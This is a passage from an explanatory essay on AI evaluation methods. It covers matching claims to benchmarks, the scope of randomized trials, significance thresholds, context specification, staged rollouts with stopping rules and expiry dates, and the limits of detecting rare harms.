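2. The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields.
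3. The model has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond existing human specialties.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA mostly supports the first claim. The second would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from open-ended questions. The third is largely unsupported, because the test leaves out reasoning outside science and many kinds of reasoning within it. They describe these ratings as subjective, but the order is hard to dispute, since each claim covers more than the one before.

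All three claims are about what the model can do. If a hospital goes further and claims that doctors who use the model will make fewer mistakes, asking the three questions will also show that this claim doesn't match the test, because the test involved no doctors.

### What a study allows its authors to say

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a more detailed version of this check in a table of "inferential scope", which lists what each kind of validity does and doesn't allow researchers to conclude. A shortened version follows.

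| Strength of the study | What it allows researchers to conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The measure captures the intended ability or outcome | Whether AI caused a change in it |
| Internal validity | Access to AI caused the difference in this study | Whether the effect holds elsewhere, or lasts |
| External validity | The result extends to a stated population and setting | Whether it holds for all users or future models |
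| Statistical conclusion validity | The effect has about this size, with this uncertainty | Whether an effect of this size matters in practice |
| Transparency and repeatability | Others can check the work and repeat it | Whether the findings are correct |

The guidelines cover only randomized trials, but the table is also useful for non-causal evaluations. A usage log may fail on the second row and still measure the right outcome precisely in the right population, and the team reporting it can still claim those strengths. The guidelines also advise teams that can't randomize to use the strongest alternative design and discuss its assumptions. One such design is the cutoff comparison from the Wisconsin dropout study.

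The guidelines propose a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims about AI. They argue that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A study meets this standard if a difference at least as large as the one it found would occur less than 0.5% of the time when AI has no effect.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real, and their studies detect 80% of the real ones. At a significance threshold of 0.05, they find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive findings are wrong. At a threshold of 0.005, they need about 70% more participants to still find 80 real effects, but they find only four or five false ones, so about 5% of their positive findings are wrong. The confidence interval for the slowdown in METR's early trial of coding tools implies a p-value of roughly 0.03, so the result would miss the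 stricter threshold.

A stricter significance level protects only against chance. The misleading comparison in the router log, for example, would easily pass the 0.005 test. The level also can't replace a decision threshold, because it doesn't account for the consequences of error. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research.

### Finding out what the buyer needs to know

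A claim can match its test perfectly and still be irrelevant to the buyer. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a step called *context specification* before any test is chosen. Evaluators ask the people who will use, oversee or be affected by a system what matters to them, then turn the answers into observable outcomes. Lin and colleagues' evaluation contract starts from a claim, and context specification helps evaluators decide which claims are worth testing.

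In their hypothetical example, a rail operator wants to use AI to rank job applicants, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether staff will rely on it too much. The evaluators record these concerns in a "Context Brief", along with the workflow, the upcoming decisions and the main uncertainties.

The brief also describes how the system might produce each outcome. For example, recruiters under time pressure might accept the top-ranked applicants by default, or a chatbot summary might shape their first impression of an applicant. A benchmark can't detect either problem, so the operator would need to observe how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the summary before the application.

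These descriptions are causal assumptions. Writing them down makes them easier to test and makes it harder to credit or blame the model for something the workflow caused. But a brief that lists "productivity" as an outcome doesn't specify whether to compare the tool with the old process, cheaper software or more recruiters, so evaluators also have to define an estimand. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing in real deployments and that many organizations lack the skills and documents it requires.

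### Rewriting an overstated finding

Suppose an agency that handles benefit claims evaluates an AI assistant and reports:

> The assistant cuts the time needed to process a claim by 30%. The agency should give it to all caseworkers.

The data come from volunteers, and the analysts left out some claims. A better report would say:

> This evaluation doesn't show how much time the assistant would save if every caseworker had it, which is what the agency wants to know. It compares 50 caseworkers who volunteered to use the assistant with 50 colleagues in the same six offices who didn't use it. Each group received 6,000 claims between January and March. The analysis excludes claims that were still open at the end of March, 2,000 from the volunteers and 1,000 from their colleagues. The volunteers spent an average of 21 minutes on each remaining claim, and their colleagues spent 30. The volunteers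 may already have been faster, or they may have received simpler claims. The exclusions could also explain the difference, which would disappear if the excluded claims took an average of 66 minutes in both groups. The evaluation didn't measure whether the decisions were correct. These results support a trial in randomly chosen offices, with caseworkers checking every decision, but not buying the assistant for all offices, reducing staff or telling the public that it saves time.

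If the excluded claims took 66 minutes on average, adding them back in would make the two groups' averages equal. The volunteers' average would be (4,000 × 21 + 2,000 × 66) / 6,000 = 36 minutes, and their colleagues' would be (5,000 × 30 + 1,000 × 66) / 6,000 = 36 minutes. A manager who knows how long difficult claims take can judge whether 66 minutes is plausible.

Just changing "cuts" to "is associated with a reduction in" would have left the recommendation unchanged, a fault that Haber and colleagues often found. The new version is much longer, and many readers will see only a headline. A fair one would be "Volunteers with the assistant closed claims faster, but the reason is unclear."

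### Using a staged release as an experiment

The agency could obtain the missing evidence from the rollout. Suppose it has 60 offices and can train only 30 in the first three months. Choosing the first 30 by lottery would make the other 30 a control group until they are trained, whereas starting with the most eager offices would repeat the original problem on a larger scale. Assigning whole offices would also prevent colleagues at neighboring desks from sharing the assistant's output between the two groups, which would weaken the comparison.

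Suppose the average time per claim varies across offices with a standard deviation of about six minutes. With 30 offices in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about three minutes. If the assistant must save two minutes per claim to pay for itself, an observed saving of seven minutes would justify continuing, because the true saving is probably between four and ten. An observed saving of three minutes would leave the decision open.

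*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) places such experiments on an "evidence ladder". The paper grew out of a discussion among experimenters, and its authors work at universities and at companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the lowest rung, simulations and offline tests screen out weak ideas. Pilots and live experiments then test the promising ones, and "holdbacks" measure long-term effects by keeping some users without the new system for longer. The agency might leave five randomly chosen offices without the assistant for a year, so that it still has a comparison group after all the other offices get it.

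Chou and colleagues don't think every decision requires every step of the ladder. To compare two versions of the assistant, for example, the agency could run a "shadow" evaluation, in which both versions process the same live claims but caseworkers see only the current version's answers, so nobody is exposed to the new version's mistakes. This shows how the outputs differ, but not how caseworkers would respond to them.

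They also treat learning from a trial as separate from deciding to launch. A trial that gives no reason to expand the assistant's use may still show which claims the assistant handles badly. They recommend keeping records of inconclusive and abandoned tests, because an archive of mainly successful tests is itself a screened sample. These recommendations rest on professional judgment, and the paper doesn't measure how much they improve decisions.

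### Stopping rules and expiry dates

Before the first office starts using the assistant, the agency should decide what would make it stop the rollout. It might audit a random sample of decisions every week and pause if the error rate is clearly higher in offices with the assistant than in offices still waiting for it. Managers who choose the rule after announcing the rollout will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

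Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agency checks its accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant has no effect. Chou and colleagues recommend "anytime-valid" methods, which use wider margins of error that remain valid however often the agency checks. The agency can also require less evidence to pause than to expand, if a mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken expansion.

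A stopping rule works only if someone keeps collecting data, and an approval that expires gives the vendor and the agency a reason to collect it. For example, permission to use the assistant might end after a year unless a new comparison shows that it still saves time without increasing errors. Without an expiry date, a provisional approval can become permanent as easily as a temporary precaution can.

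New data are also needed because people find new uses for AI systems. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment that tests a coding agent on routine debugging, after which users start giving the agent large code migrations. Analysts can reweight the results if the mix of tasks changes, but reweighting cannot recover the effect on a task the experiment never included. An approval could therefore also lapse when the vendor replaces the model or a new use becomes common.

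The approval must not expire before the study's results are due. If the results will take 18 months and the approval lasts one year, the agency will have to either withdraw a possibly useful system or renew it without the results. After several automatic renewals, people will stop taking the deadline seriously. The agency should also specify what counts as new data, since another year of records from volunteers would have the same flaws as the original evaluation.

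### Harms that follow-up catches too late

Staged releases are poor at detecting rare harms. If a system causes no harm in n independent uses, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/n. After 300,000 uses without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 incidents a year at 100 million uses a year. Lengthening the first stage helps, but to find harms that occur once in 100 million uses, a developer would have to release the system almost fully.

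With irreversible harms, a stopping rule takes effect only after some damage has happened. That may be acceptable if the first stage is small and the harm is limited, as with a delayed payment that the agency can later correct, but it is unacceptable if one failure could kill many people. Developers can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, so they could first offer the model through their own service. But that stage would show only how people behave while the safeguards are in place, and users who download the model may remove them.

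When harm spreads to the control group, that group is no longer a valid comparison. Suppose a developer gives half of all regions access to a model that criminals use to write scam emails, and the criminals send those emails everywhere. Fraud rises from 20 to 30 victims per month in every region, with or without access. The comparison between regions shows no effect, although the release has increased fraud by half. Assigning access by country would help only if the harm stayed within each country's borders.

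For these harms, a developer has to rely more on pre-release evidence, such as red-team tests and simulations. Chou and colleagues disagree among themselves about when simulated evidence can replace live experiments. They point out that simulation is most attractive when real tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, but that a biased simulation may also do the most damage in those cases. For example, a driverless-car company can simulate crashes to avoid real ones, but if it leaves out a rare situation, that situation may first be tested on a public road.
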